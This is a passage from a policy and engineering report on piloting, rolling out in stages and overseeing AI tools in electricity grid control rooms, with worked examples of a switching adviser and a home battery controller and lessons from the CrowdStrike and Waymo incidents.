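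Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) raises a similar concern about a pilot that would use generative AI to organise old equipment records and fill in gaps. Participants in the discussion wanted evidence that the system would perform reliably across different kinds of equipment, including where data was incomplete. An inexpensive remedy is to add an old site with poor records to the pilot, in shadow mode if necessary, and report its results separately, because an average across all sites could hide poor performance there.

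Staff may also record a dangerous recommendation as a success. In the earlier example of three lines into a city, the N-1 limit was 2,000 MW. If the switching adviser recommends an arrangement that puts 2,400 MW on those lines and no line fails that day, the city keeps its power. Reviewers therefore have to check every recommendation against the N-1 rule, whatever happened afterwards. Otherwise, a record of "900 faultless recommendations" could reflect only good luck that summer.

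If a software update installs a new model on day 60, only the last 300 recommendations come from the version the operator would roll out, and the upper bound triples to 1%. Operators can freeze the software during the pilot, except for urgent security fixes, or restart the count after an update.

### Replaying past events and simulating new ones

A 90-day pilot might include one severe storm or none, but ten years of operators' records might contain dozens. In a replay, engineers feed the AI the data that the control room received during a past event, minute by minute, and examine what it would have recommended.

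Replay has two main weaknesses. The records show what happened after the engineers' decisions, so if the AI recommends something different, staff need a simulator to work out what would have followed. The model's training data may also include the same events, which would make the model look better than it is. The operator should therefore set some events aside before training or use ones that happened after it.

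Simulation can also cover events that have never occurred. A network with 1,000 major components has 1,000 ways to lose one of them and 499,500 ways to lose two. A computer that needs a second for each case could simulate every pair in under six days. A live pilot could not test nearly as many, and no operator would want to cause these failures on a working grid.

But a simulator contains only the behaviour that engineers put into it. Before the Blue Cut fire, a simulation that assumed solar farms would stay connected during a brief fault would have missed the loss of 1,200 MW, however many times engineers ran it. For the same reason, an operator can't add a million simulated successes to its 900 live ones and recalculate the bound.

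Respondents quoted in Ofgem's *AI technical sandbox consultation outcome* (2026) wanted synthetic data, which software generates to resemble real records, for testing rare scenarios. Participants in the February Reg Lab warned that it could introduce safety-critical errors or create misplaced confidence when nobody knows how good the underlying data is. Both groups are right. Simulated and synthetic tests are very good at revealing faults, so an operator should run them before the pilot, but passing them is weaker evidence that no faults remain.

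### The US exemption for federal pilots

The US government's AI rules for federal agencies include an exemption for pilots. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memorandum known as M-25-21, set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, safety or critical infrastructure. The memorandum covers government corporations such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large power producer, but not private utilities.

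Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment that includes an independent review. It must then monitor the system, train its operators, and provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. It must also collect feedback from users and, where appropriate, give affected people a way to appeal.

A pilot is exempt from these practices if it meets four conditions:

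- It is limited in scale and duration.
- The agency's chief AI officer certifies that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- People who may interact with the AI can opt in and out when possible, with enough notice to make an informed decision.
- The agency still applies the minimum practices where practicable.

The last condition narrows the exemption, because an agency that could reasonably test a switching adviser in simulation still has to do so. But the agency itself judges how much testing is practicable, and a team in a hurry may decide on very little.

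The other conditions suit a chatbot for benefit claims better than a power grid. "Limited scale" is not defined in megawatts or customers, and no condition explicitly restricts what the AI may do. Nobody can opt out of the transmission network the way customers can opt out of a home battery trial. A pilot also gets less outside scrutiny than a waiver, which is the other way to avoid a minimum practice. The chief AI officer must justify a waiver in writing, recertify it every year and report it to the budget office within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

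M-25-21 was still in force in August 2026, when the government's personnel office advised agencies on how it applies to hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that agencies have often concluded that AI is not high-impact if it doesn't make the decision directly. If an agency reasoned this way about a switching adviser, the minimum practices wouldn't apply even at full scale, and the agency wouldn't need the pilot exemption.

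The text gives that reasoning limited support. Vought wrote that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an engineer's presence alone doesn't determine whether a system is high-impact. The personnel office's argument relies on an official who independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, which an engineer with two minutes to approve a switching action can hardly do.

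### Ofgem's AI Reg Lab and technical sandbox

Ofgem has two AI schemes, and neither touches the live grid or gives a company permission to deploy anything. The AI Reg Lab is what Ofgem calls a "table-top exercise", in which an energy company and its technology partner discuss a real or hypothetical use of AI with Ofgem's staff and independent experts. After a trial in February 2025, Ofgem made the lab permanent that October, with a session every four months.

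Participants in the February 2026 session, on the equipment-records pilot, also called for a clear distinction between authoritative data and the AI's guesses, and for a full record of what the system changed and why. According to Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab High level findings for licensees and stakeholders* (2026), participants in a later session favoured "a human-led, AI-assisted decision environment". Discussions like these can reveal a missing safeguard before anyone has paid for the software, but they cannot show how often the software is wrong.

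The technical sandbox is meant to provide that kind of evidence. Ofgem's *AI Technical Sandbox* (2026) proposed it in January, and on 3 June Ofgem decided to run a 12-month pilot. Licensed energy companies, other market participants and operators of essential services can lead a project, while technology firms can join only as partners. Project teams will test AI on representative, anonymised or synthetic data, separately from live systems and against criteria agreed in advance. Ofgem planned to open applications in late autumn 2026, start the first tests in early 2027 and publish the lessons by the end of that year.

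Respondents to the consultation asked Ofgem to examine whole workflows as well as models, and to set stricter requirements for AI that affects critical infrastructure. Ofgem agreed to match governance to the nature, scale and complexity of each project. A sandbox can only partly imitate a workflow. It can't show how a tired engineer on a night shift treats advice, or how real household batteries respond to a command. Some respondents to an earlier consultation pointed out that the sandbox could also create risks, such as leaks of sensitive data.

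The American exemption relaxes requirements for a trial that may be live, whereas Ofgem's sandbox moves early testing away from live equipment. For switching and battery control, Ofgem's approach is safer because the AI's first mistakes do no damage. However, the operator learns later how people and equipment respond, and will still need a live pilot afterwards. If that pilot requires a rule change, the company can apply to Ofgem's separate Energy Regulation Sandbox, which allows live trials. The UK government also plans to legislate for an AI Growth Lab, which would temporarily modify rules to let companies test AI in real conditions.

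### Safeguards no pilot should drop

Some work can wait until after a pilot. An operator doesn't need a training programme for 3,000 people when 20 will use the system, or a ten-year maintenance plan for software that it may abandon in three months. But it should keep the safeguards that prevent lasting damage, and those without which it would learn very little:

- **Limited authority:** Equipment outside the AI's control enforces the limit, and staff try to get past it before the pilot starts.
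- **A working fallback:** The existing method stays ready, and any engineer on shift can switch the AI off without asking the project team.
- **Earlier tests:** The system has already gone through replays and simulations of storms, multiple faults and corrupted data.
- **Records:** Staff log the inputs, outputs, software version and their own response, including every recommendation they reject.
- **Outside approval:** A named person who doesn't work on the project approves the start and can stop the pilot.
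- **Notice:** Line workers and households know about the trial, and households can leave it.
- **Stop conditions:** The operator writes down what counts as an error, and which errors end the pilot, before seeing any results.

The limits and stop conditions will differ from one system to another. These are illustrations, and each operator would have to set its own figures:

| System | Limit during the pilot | Stop at once if |
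|---|---|---|
| Procedure assistant | One depot, with the approved procedure shown beside every answer | An answer names the wrong switch to lock open |
| Demand forecaster | Can change the amount of reserve by no more than 200 MW from the existing method | Its forecasts would have left reserve too low twice in one week |
| Switching adviser | Planned outages in calm weather, with a separate N-1 check on every recommendation | An unsafe recommendation gets past the check |
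| Battery controller | 200 homes (1 MW), with a separate limiter on how fast their output can change | The batteries fail to respond to an "off" command |

None of these safeguards is very expensive at the scale of a pilot. The N-1 check uses calculations that control rooms already run, and a limiter for 1 MW of batteries is a small engineering job. The forecaster's 200 MW limit would cost the operator some of the possible savings for a few months, which seems reasonable while nobody knows how the forecaster behaves in a cold spell.

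Every pilot also needs an end date on which the system switches off by default. Expanding the pilot requires a separate decision with its own criteria, and the operator may need several weeks to examine the results. If the AI keeps running during those weeks because nobody has objected, the pilot has become a small permanent deployment without the required assessment.

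## Moving from a pilot to wide rollout

After a successful pilot, an operator will usually want to use the AI system in every region. Wide rollout means routine use across many sites or users, without the special attention a pilot receives. The system then makes more decisions, so it makes more errors even if its error rate stays low. Wide rollout also changes the conditions in which people use the system, and operators can learn little about those changes from a pilot in one place.

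### What changes as a deployment grows

New sites differ from the pilot site. A switching adviser that worked well in a region with modern sensors may next be used in a region with old equipment, more solar power and fewer spare lines. Driverless cars have the same problem. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis kept meeting situations they weren't prepared to handle as the company expanded to 15 American cities.

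When a pilot expands to a wide rollout, its specialists move on to other work and ordinary shift staff take over the checking. Staff lose practice in the fallback procedure for working without the AI, and new recruits may never have used it. The UK government warns of this as a risk to examine, because staff could become less able to challenge an AI system's decisions or diagnose its failures. It offers no measurements, but an operator could collect its own by timing a shift that works without the AI.

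Operators also come to depend more on their supplier. An operator can drop a pilot supplier in a day, but after three years of routine use it may have cancelled the licence for its old software, and the supplier will know more about the tool's settings than anyone in the control room. Other companies may rely on the same supplier. The UK government gives the example of one cloud provider serving both the system operator and major generators, so that a single disruption affects them all.

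After wide rollout, an update that would have affected one pilot site can reach every site within an hour, so a supplier's small mistake can lead to a common-cause failure.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, it sent Windows machines a small file describing new kinds of attack to look for, and machines that loaded the file crashed. The company withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

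CrowdStrike's new type of file could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never read it. One of the files released on 19 July required a specific value there, so the software read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker missed the problem because it tested files as if the software supplied all 21 values.

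CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). New versions went to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company classed its attack-description files as configuration data, designed them for a quick response to new threats, and released them without those stages. It relied instead on a stress test from March, its automatic checker and the success of four earlier files of the same type.

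Four successes are very weak evidence. The exact version of the 3/*n* bound, which is needed for such a small number, allows a failure rate as high as 53%. These four successes also provided no evidence about the fault, because none of them had used the 21st value.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes what the company changed. Each new file now goes to a small test group, known as a canary, and then to progressively larger groups. Before each expansion, CrowdStrike waits to collect data on how the machines are behaving, and it withdraws the file if it finds a problem. Customers have more control over when and where they receive these files. The company also corrected the checker, made the software stop reading at the end of its list, and hired two outside firms to review its code.

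Releasing the update to a small group first would almost certainly have exposed this fault, because the machines crashed so soon. A flaw in grid AI could take much longer to appear. After a bad update, an AI tool that advises on switching might give sound recommendations all summer and fail in the first winter storm. The outage shows that a company can stage one kind of update carefully and still cause enormous damage through another. It isn't evidence of how often AI fails, because the faulty file wasn't an AI model.

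### The Waymo backlog of December 2025

Staged updates don't solve a problem that arises only when many copies of a system need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion.

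According to Waymo's filing to California's utilities commission (Waymo, 2026), some signals were dark by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them unrelated to dark signals. The city's transport planning agency, SFCTA, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently because it counted stops as cars. It also reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters.

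The company's phone line for emergency services was also overloaded. City staff called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It was revising them to "match our current scale". Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That may be enough when requests arrive at random, but in a blackout hundreds of cars send them at once.

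A control room could have the same problem. At full scale, the switching adviser might make 400 recommendations a day, or about 17 an hour. An engineer who needs two minutes to check each one can handle 30 an hour. If a storm leads to 90 recommendations in an hour, 60 will still be waiting at the end of it, and the last will wait another two hours. By then the flows on the lines will have changed and the advice may be wrong. The average daily workload is therefore a poor guide to how many engineers the rollout needs.

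Stopping to wait for help is a safe response for one self-driving car on a quiet street, but not for hundreds in a congested city. Similarly, one home battery that stops discharging when it loses contact with its controller does no harm, but if 50,000 do so together, the grid loses 250 MW. The batteries might therefore need to wind down gradually and at different times.

The comparison has limits. A system operator can't suspend the grid the way Waymo could suspend its service and send cars back to their depots. The backlog also doesn't show whether the remote workers gave good answers.

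Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that the company can now send instructions to the whole fleet during a regional outage, so cars don't have to send a request for each dark signal. This should prevent a similar backlog, but it removes some of the human checks, and a mistaken instruction could now affect every car at once.

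A Reuters analysis, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), reports that Koopman and another expert, Missy Cummings, want robotaxi companies to need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Waymo argued in its filing that companies with established road experience should not have to attest to it again each time they extend their operations. This is reasonable for ordinary driving, but the backlog depended on how many cars needed help at once. Waymo had more than 100 million driverless miles behind it in December, and a small fleet would not have revealed the problem however many more miles it drove.

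### How to expand in stages

CrowdStrike's new procedure is a useful starting point for grid companies, although they will usually need longer waits and stricter evidence. The steps are:

1. **Set the gate.** A gate is a decision point at which stated evidence must be met before a deployment expands. As in the pilot, the operator writes its criteria down in advance and someone outside the project decides. If the evidence is incomplete, the deployment stays the same size.
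2. **Choose a small first group.** It should include difficult sites, and the grid should be able to stay within limits even if the AI fails at all of them together.
3. **Wait for the right conditions.** A demand forecaster needs to experience winter evenings as well as sunny spring weekends, when rooftop solar sharply reduces demand on the grid. A mild winter may not be a good test, so the gate should specify conditions, such as five storms, as well as a length of time.
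4. **Set halting limits.** These are measurements that stop the expansion or switch off the AI without anyone having to call a meeting. They should cover the workload of the people who check the AI as well as its errors.
5. **Test the rollback.** Staff practise returning to the earlier version or the fallback before they need to.
6. **Reassess after changes.** A new model or data source can make earlier evidence irrelevant.

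Operators can't always roll out a system region by region. A national demand forecaster, for example, produces one forecast for the whole country. In that case, they could raise the pilot's 200 MW limit on reserve changes to 500 MW and later remove it.

### An illustrative sequence for the switching adviser

Suppose a country has 20 control regions of similar size. The pilot covered planned outages in one of them, in calm weather. All the figures below are invented to show the method:

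| Stage | Where | Recommendations a day | Minimum time | Acceptable rate of unsafe recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 1 region, calm weather only | 10 | 90 days | None observed |
| First group | 2 regions, one with old equipment | 40 | 12 months and five storms | 1 in 1,000 |
| Second group | 8 regions | 160 | 12 months | 1 in 4,000 |
| Wide rollout | 20 regions | 400 | No end date | 1 in 10,000 |

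As in the pilot, a separate check blocks recommendations that would break the N-1 rule. If one gets past the check, the operator switches the adviser off everywhere.

The acceptable rate of unsafe recommendations becomes stricter as the rollout expands because the system makes more recommendations. At 1 in 1,000, the first group would produce about 15 unsafe recommendations a year and the full rollout would produce 146, any of which the check could miss. Tightening the rate at each stage keeps the total at about 15 a year.

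They also make it possible to use the same halting limit at every stage. About 1.2 unsafe recommendations every 30 days would be normal. If the operator halted the adviser whenever there were two, it would do so in about a third of all 30-day periods just by chance. With a limit of five, false alarms would occur in fewer than 1% of periods. If the true error rate rose fivefold, the adviser would have about a 71% chance of reaching that limit within the first 30 days. (These figures assume that errors are independent. A storm could cause five in one evening, which would also be a good reason to halt.)

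A second limit could pause new recommendations, except the most urgent, when more than ten are waiting for an engineer.

To pass the gate after the first group, the adviser would have to be on course for no more than 1 unsafe recommendation in 4,000. It would make 14,600 recommendations in the year, so no more than three could be unsafe. Three would not prove that the true rate was low enough, since it could plausibly be about twice the limit. To prove that at the usual 95% confidence level, the adviser would have to make no unsafe recommendations all year. Accepting three seems reasonable to me only because the separate check remains in place and the second group will test the rate again.

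The first gate has to rely more on other evidence, because the pilot was too short to establish even a rate of 1 in 1,000 and included no storms. Before letting the adviser work in storms, the operator would need good results from replays and simulations, and enough engineers on shift to handle a surge.

### Rolling back and making changes

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file quickly, but that didn't repair the machines that had already crashed. Microsoft published instructions for fixing them by hand and assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers. The number of Windows machines online with CrowdStrike's software didn't return to about 99% of its usual level until 29 July, ten days after the update.

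A rollback test should therefore start with the AI already broken and perhaps the communications link down. A home battery could keep the last working version of its software and return to it without contacting the supplier. The switching adviser is easy to turn off, but any lines that engineers opened on its advice will still be open, so the engineers need a list of those lines and a safe order for restoring the network. Each region could also run one shift a month without the adviser to keep staff in practice.

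Before it becomes dependent on the supplier, the operator should secure a contractual right to delay an update and keep using the previous version. It can then update a few regions at a time. Delaying a security fix leaves a known weakness open, so an urgent fix might run in the first regions for a day, instead of months, before the others receive it.

Deciding what counts as a change is hard. CrowdStrike's staged release process covered its software but not the files that altered what the software did. A grid company could make the same mistake with a new weather feed, a retrained model or extra documents for the procedure assistant. The UK government gives the example of a routine model update that subtly changes how batteries across a region charge and discharge. Changes to the grid itself, such as a new line or wind farm, can also make previously safe switching advice unsafe.

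Repeating the whole sequence after every small change would be disproportionate. The operator could instead run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 past situations. If their recommendations differ in only a few cases and engineers judge those differences safe, the rollout can continue. If they differ in many, the new version goes back to the first group. This comparison can miss faults that the chosen situations don't trigger. CrowdStrike's automated tests, for example, used 12 cases that all accepted any value for the 21st item.

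### Useful tools that never leave the trial stage

Long waits and strict gates can also keep good tools out of use. Yu found in the June 2026 interim plan for the UK government that promising AI applications often stay in trials. One reason is that the benefits may be spread across the whole electricity system while a single organisation bears the costs and risks.

An AI tool could pass every safety test and still never reach routine use if the company paying for it receives too little of the saving. For example, a local network company might spend £3 million on a tool that saves £12 million in national balancing costs. If the company receives only £1 million of that saving, it loses £2 million, and it also takes the blame if something goes wrong.

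One of Yu's two surveys went only to technology providers and research organisations, which have an interest in wider adoption. The interim plan doesn't include a count of the tools stuck in trials or an estimate of how much they would save. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish that most of these tools should be rolled out. Wilden reports that wider use in the United States is being held back by uneven results and outputs that nobody can audit, which are good reasons for caution.

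Yu also found that data is often unavailable in a usable form, and that companies may avoid even mature technology when they don't know what assurance regulators expect. Published gates could help with this uncertainty, because companies would know in advance what evidence was enough. Ofgem's *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector* proposes good-practice guidance on assurance. Neither the gates nor the guidance would fix the incentives, but a regulator could address them by letting the local company keep a larger share of the savings. This would encourage rollout without weakening any safeguard.

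The government has been slow to settle its own approach. Yu's final review, *AI deployment in electricity networks* (September 2026), recommends ways to speed up the use of proven AI and to govern greater autonomy. Under the interim plan, a government strategy was due by the end of the year, but McCluskey, the energy minister responsible, now expects to publish it in 2027.

### The cost of waiting

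The staged sequence for the switching adviser would take more than two years and delay some of the savings. Suppose the adviser would save £20 million a year at full scale, and that savings are proportional to the number of recommendations it makes. The first group would save £2 million in its year, and the second would save £8 million in the next. Immediate rollout after the pilot would save £40 million over the same two years, so staging would cost £30 million in lost savings.

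If a major blackout would cost £1 billion, staging pays for itself on average only if it reduces the chance of one by at least three percentage points over those two years, which is a large reduction. With a reliable N-1 check on every recommendation, immediate rollout might add much less risk than that. The average leaves out the extra weight that society gives to disasters, and a blackout could also end the use of AI in control rooms for years. Still, the calculation is a good reason to try to shorten the sequence.

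The operator could run the adviser in shadow mode in the other 18 regions while the first group uses it. This would provide evidence from many more storms and types of equipment at little risk. If the results were good, the operator might cut the second stage to six months that include a winter. On the same assumptions, this would recover £6 million of the lost savings. The operator would still need the live stages to see how engineers respond to the adviser.

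The balance is different for the other systems. Xinhua puts the savings from Britain's solar forecasting tool at £30 million a year, so each month's delay to a comparable tool would cost about £2.5 million. Because staff can quickly measure and correct a forecaster's ordinary errors, it makes sense to let such a tool influence reserve levels early, within limits, and to relax those limits as it performs well in each season. Climate Action's figure of £8 billion a year in balancing costs by 2030 is a poor argument for going faster, because it covers the whole bill, not just the part that one tool could save.

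An operator should not roll out a battery controller beyond a small group if the controller has no limiter. Adding a limiter would reduce the risk sooner than waiting another year, and would let the operator expand with less evidence about the AI itself.

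## Dividing authority between AI and grid operators

A limiter restricts what an AI system can do by itself. An operator can also require an engineer's approval, or allow the system only to give advice. The right choice depends largely on whether a person would have time to catch a mistake.

### Five levels of authority

| Level | What the AI does | What a person does | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
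| Informs | Supplies facts, a forecast or a warning | Works out what to do | Nothing happens |
| Recommends | Proposes a specific action | Decides, then acts through the usual controls | Nothing happens |
| Acts after approval | Prepares an action and carries it out when a person agrees | Approves or rejects | Nothing happens |
| Acts unless vetoed | Announces an action and carries it out after a delay | Can cancel during the delay | The action goes ahead |
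| Acts alone within fixed limits | Acts at once, inside limits it cannot change | Sets the limits, watches the results, can stop the system | The action has already happened |

Giving engineers a veto instead of requiring their approval is a bigger change than it looks, because silence then counts as consent. An engineer who hasn't answered during a storm may be on the phone to a power station, and under a veto rule the AI's action would go ahead unread instead of waiting for approval.

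An AI that only recommends actions needs no connection to the breakers, because the engineer enters the command in the ordinary control system. An AI that acts after approval does need a live connection, so a software fault or an intruder could send a command that nobody approved.

It makes sense to set the level of autonomy for each action rather than for a whole product. A battery controller might trade freely within 50 MW and need approval to go further. The level can also drop when conditions worsen, and the UK government lists the ability to "revert to less autonomous modes" among the fallbacks that AI in the energy system may need. But someone has to be ready to take the work back, which is hard if a controller hands thousands of decisions to control room staff during a storm, when they are busiest.

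### How much time a decision needs

A person can approve an action only if everything fits into the time available:

computing time + person's time + time to carry out the action < time until harm

Suppose a line can carry an overload for 20 minutes. If the software needs one minute to find a remedy, an engineer needs four to check it, and the switching takes one, the whole process takes six minutes and there is time for the engineer to approve the remedy. An engineer can't approve an action due in two seconds, because reading the alarm takes longer than that. A veto has the same problem if the engineer has ten seconds to cancel a proposal that takes four minutes to understand.

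A backlog like Waymo's can also leave the engineer too little time to check each proposal. If five such proposals arrive together, the engineer finishes checking the fifth after 21 minutes, and by then the line has passed its limit.

People can sometimes approve a fast action in advance. At noon, engineers can study what should happen if a certain line fails that evening, then arm a conventional relay to disconnect a wind farm if it does. The relay acts in a fraction of a second, but people have had hours to consider the action. An AI system could help find the cases worth preparing for without controlling anything. Advance approval works only for events that someone has foreseen, but for those it is probably the best way to combine speed with human review.

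### What real oversight requires

Operators need more than time to oversee an AI system. The UK government describes a control-room operator who is formally responsible for the network's security but cannot meaningfully scrutinise an AI system that processes thousands of variables per second. Even with a whole afternoon to review a decision, that operator could still be unable to tell whether the AI was right.

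An engineer reviewing an AI's recommendation needs information that doesn't come from the AI, such as a separate calculation or a reading from a different meter. A screen that shows the recommendation beside the AI's own explanation doesn't provide an independent check.

The reviewer also needs to be competent, which in a control room depends heavily on experience. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from the US national laboratory formerly called NREL, applies the psychologist Gary Klein's model of rapid decisions to grid operators. In this model, an operator notices an alarm, recalls a similar case, tests a response in a study or simulation, and then acts. The switching adviser's main value is finding options that engineers would miss. Engineers reviewing those options would have no similar case to recall, so they would have to rely much more on the simulation.

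Engineers must be able to refuse the AI's recommendations without facing extra work or pressure from managers. If accepting takes one click and refusing requires a written explanation, the company discourages refusal, even if its policy allows it. A manager also discourages refusal by asking afterwards why the night shift spent £40,000 on turning down wind farms when the AI had offered a free remedy.

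Finally, engineers need an alternative when they reject the AI's proposal. An engineer who rejects a switching proposal can reduce the wind farms' output instead, provided that staff still know how to arrange it and have enough time.

A grid operator should assess an AI system as though it acted alone unless the staff who approve its actions have enough time, independent information, the competence to judge those actions, the freedom to refuse them and a workable alternative. Requiring approval doesn't make the system any safer if the person giving it has no basis for refusing.

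### The switching adviser: one decision in full

In this invented case, a windy region sends 1,950 MW to a city and a nearby town. Four main lines run directly to the city, each on its own towers and able to carry 1,000 MW. A smaller line, the town link, connects the windy region to the town, which uses 120 MW. Two more lines, each able to carry 250 MW, connect the town to the city. The town link can carry 300 MW indefinitely, or 340 MW for 20 minutes.

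At 14:00 a fault disconnects one of the main lines. The power it was carrying shifts immediately to the other lines, in proportions that depend on each line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current). For a quick estimate, engineers multiply each line's flow by its reactance to get a "drop". The total drop must be the same along every route between two places. In this example, each main line and the town link have a reactance of 1, and each town–city line has a reactance of 2. The two town–city lines are in parallel, so together they act like a single line with a reactance of 1.

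Call the flow on each main line *m*, the flow on the town link *F*, and the number of main lines *n*. The town uses 120 MW of what reaches it and the rest continues to the city, so:

*F* + (*F* − 120) = *m*

*n* × *m* + *F* = 1,950

With four main lines in service, each carries 420 MW and the town link carries 270 MW. With only three, each carries 540 MW and the link carries 330 MW, which is above the link's permanent limit. The engineer then has 20 minutes to bring the link's load back within that limit.

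The adviser first considers opening one of the two town–city lines. This raises the impedance of the route through the town, so the flow on the link drops to 267 MW. The link is no longer overloaded, so the proposal passes the power-flow check.

Conventional software then runs the N-1 check by removing each remaining component in turn. If a second main line failed, the link would carry 347 MW, more than it can carry even for 20 minutes, so the software rejects the proposal.

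The adviser's other idea is to open the town link itself, so that the town draws its 120 MW from the city. This passes both checks:

| Situation | Each main line (limit 1,000 MW) | Town link (limit 300 MW, or 340 MW briefly) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 420 MW | 270 MW |
| After the fault | 540 MW | 330 MW |
| One town–city line open | 561 MW | 267 MW |
| The same, if another main line fails | 801 MW | **347 MW** |
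| Town link open | 650 MW | 0 |
| The same, if another main line fails | 975 MW | 0 |

(Control rooms solve fuller equations that also cover voltage. An arrangement can satisfy every megawatt limit and still leave the voltage too low.)

The N-1 check uses conventional software because such software gives the same answer every time and engineers can trace how it got there. The check is not completely independent of the adviser, since both rely on the same record of which breakers are open. The engineer can partly check that record by comparing meters at the two ends of the link. If 330 MW leaves the windy region, nearly 330 MW should arrive at the town.

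The engineer's screen should state what the proposal would make worse as well as what it would fix. In this case it would give:

- the action, which is to open the town link, and the flows before and after
- the worst result of one more failure, 975 MW on lines that can carry 1,000 MW
- the drawback, that the town would have two supply lines instead of three
- the condition, that the region's total output must stay below 2,000 MW
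- the rejected proposal and the reason it failed
- the alternative, which is to turn down the wind farms by 490 MW
- the latest time to decide, 14:12

The 490 MW comes from the same equations. With the link closed, the region could send only 1,460 MW if the link had to stay within 340 MW after another main line failed. If turning down the wind and replacing it costs £80 per megawatt-hour, the alternative costs £39,200 an hour. The alternative also limits the time to decide. Turning down the wind farms takes perhaps five minutes and the engineer wants three minutes to spare, which leaves 12 of the original 20. An engineer still deciding at 14:18 could only accept.

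Suppose the engineer knows that the wind is picking up. Another 100 MW would break the 2,000 MW condition, so the engineer accepts the proposal at 14:06 but also caps the region's output at 1,980 MW. This is better than simply accepting or rejecting the proposal, and a screen with only those two options would discourage it.

The engineer opens the link through the ordinary control system and checks the meters. Each main line should carry about 650 MW. If one carried 750 MW, the computer's model of the network would be wrong, and the engineer would turn down the wind farms while colleagues looked for the error.

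The control room records the data and software versions, both proposals, the results of the checks, the engineer's decision and reasons, and the power flows afterwards. It also records that the link is open on purpose. Otherwise, the next shift might not know why the town's supply is weaker.

Repair crews return the main line to service at 17:30. Engineers restore the main line before closing the town link, because closing the link first would put 330 MW back on it. They then run the N-1 check again and confirm that the voltages on the two sides of the open breaker are closely in step, since a large mismatch would cause a surge. Then they close the link, and the flows return to 420 MW and 270 MW if the wind hasn't changed.

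In this case the adviser only made recommendations. If it could have operated the breaker after approval, the engineer might have saved one minute out of 20, which is too little to justify connecting an AI system to the breakers.

### The battery controller: oversight without approval

A controller that sends each of 50,000 home batteries a new setting every four seconds sends 45 million settings an hour, too many for people to approve individually. The World Economic Forum's *How AI and power systems are rewriting each other's rules* (2026) describes AI turning buildings and storage into "autonomous energy managers". *AI In Grid Operations*, a market report by the consultancy Verdantix, finds that security, regulatory and operational risks still limit autonomous control in real time. People can still oversee such a controller, but mostly before and after it acts.

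Dividing authority starts with engineered limits, which equipment enforces regardless of what the AI commands. Suppose each battery's electronics limit changes in its output to 0.5 kilowatts a minute. Across 50,000 homes that is 25 MW a minute, so the fleet's full swing of 500 MW takes 20 minutes instead of a few seconds. This gives people time to step in, and the limit works even if the central computer fails, because each battery applies it locally.

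This limit would also prevent the batteries from steadying the grid's frequency, which requires a response in about a second. The operator could program each battery with a fixed rule for this. For example, the battery would discharge a set amount when frequency drops below a set level, whatever the AI was doing. The AI would then handle the slower work of buying and selling electricity.

A limit set for each battery needs revising as the fleet grows. At 100,000 homes, the same limit of 0.5 kilowatts a minute allows the fleet's total power to change by 50 megawatts a minute. The AI and its ordinary updates must not be able to alter the limit, or one bad update could remove it from every home at once.

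Alarms should use meters that the controller doesn't run. If the fleet's measured output strays 20 MW from its declared plan, an alarm goes to someone with the authority to stop it. If the grid could absorb an unplanned change of 150 MW, and the fleet's output is limited to changing by 25 MW a minute, that person has just over five minutes to act. Without the limit, the alarm would come too late to prevent the change.

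Staff can also review a sample of past decisions. A week has 2,016 five-minute periods. If the controller behaved badly in 1% of them, a random sample of 300 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of those periods, but a sample that size would miss a single dangerous period 85% of the time. Reviewers should therefore add the periods with the largest swings, the most unusual prices and the most extreme weather to the random sample.

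If the company switches off its central computer, the batteries may keep following their last instruction. To stop safely, each battery needs a rule for losing contact, such as gradually reducing its power to zero if no new command arrives for a minute. If each battery reduces its output by 0.5 kilowatts a minute, a fleet discharging at full power would take ten minutes to stop, which gives the system operator time to replace 250 MW.

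The company has to test this on real homes. If it sends a stop command to 500 randomly chosen batteries and 20 don't stop, about 2,000 in the whole fleet probably wouldn't either, leaving 10 MW out of control. It should also test the rule for what batteries do when they lose contact, because a stop command can't reach them then.

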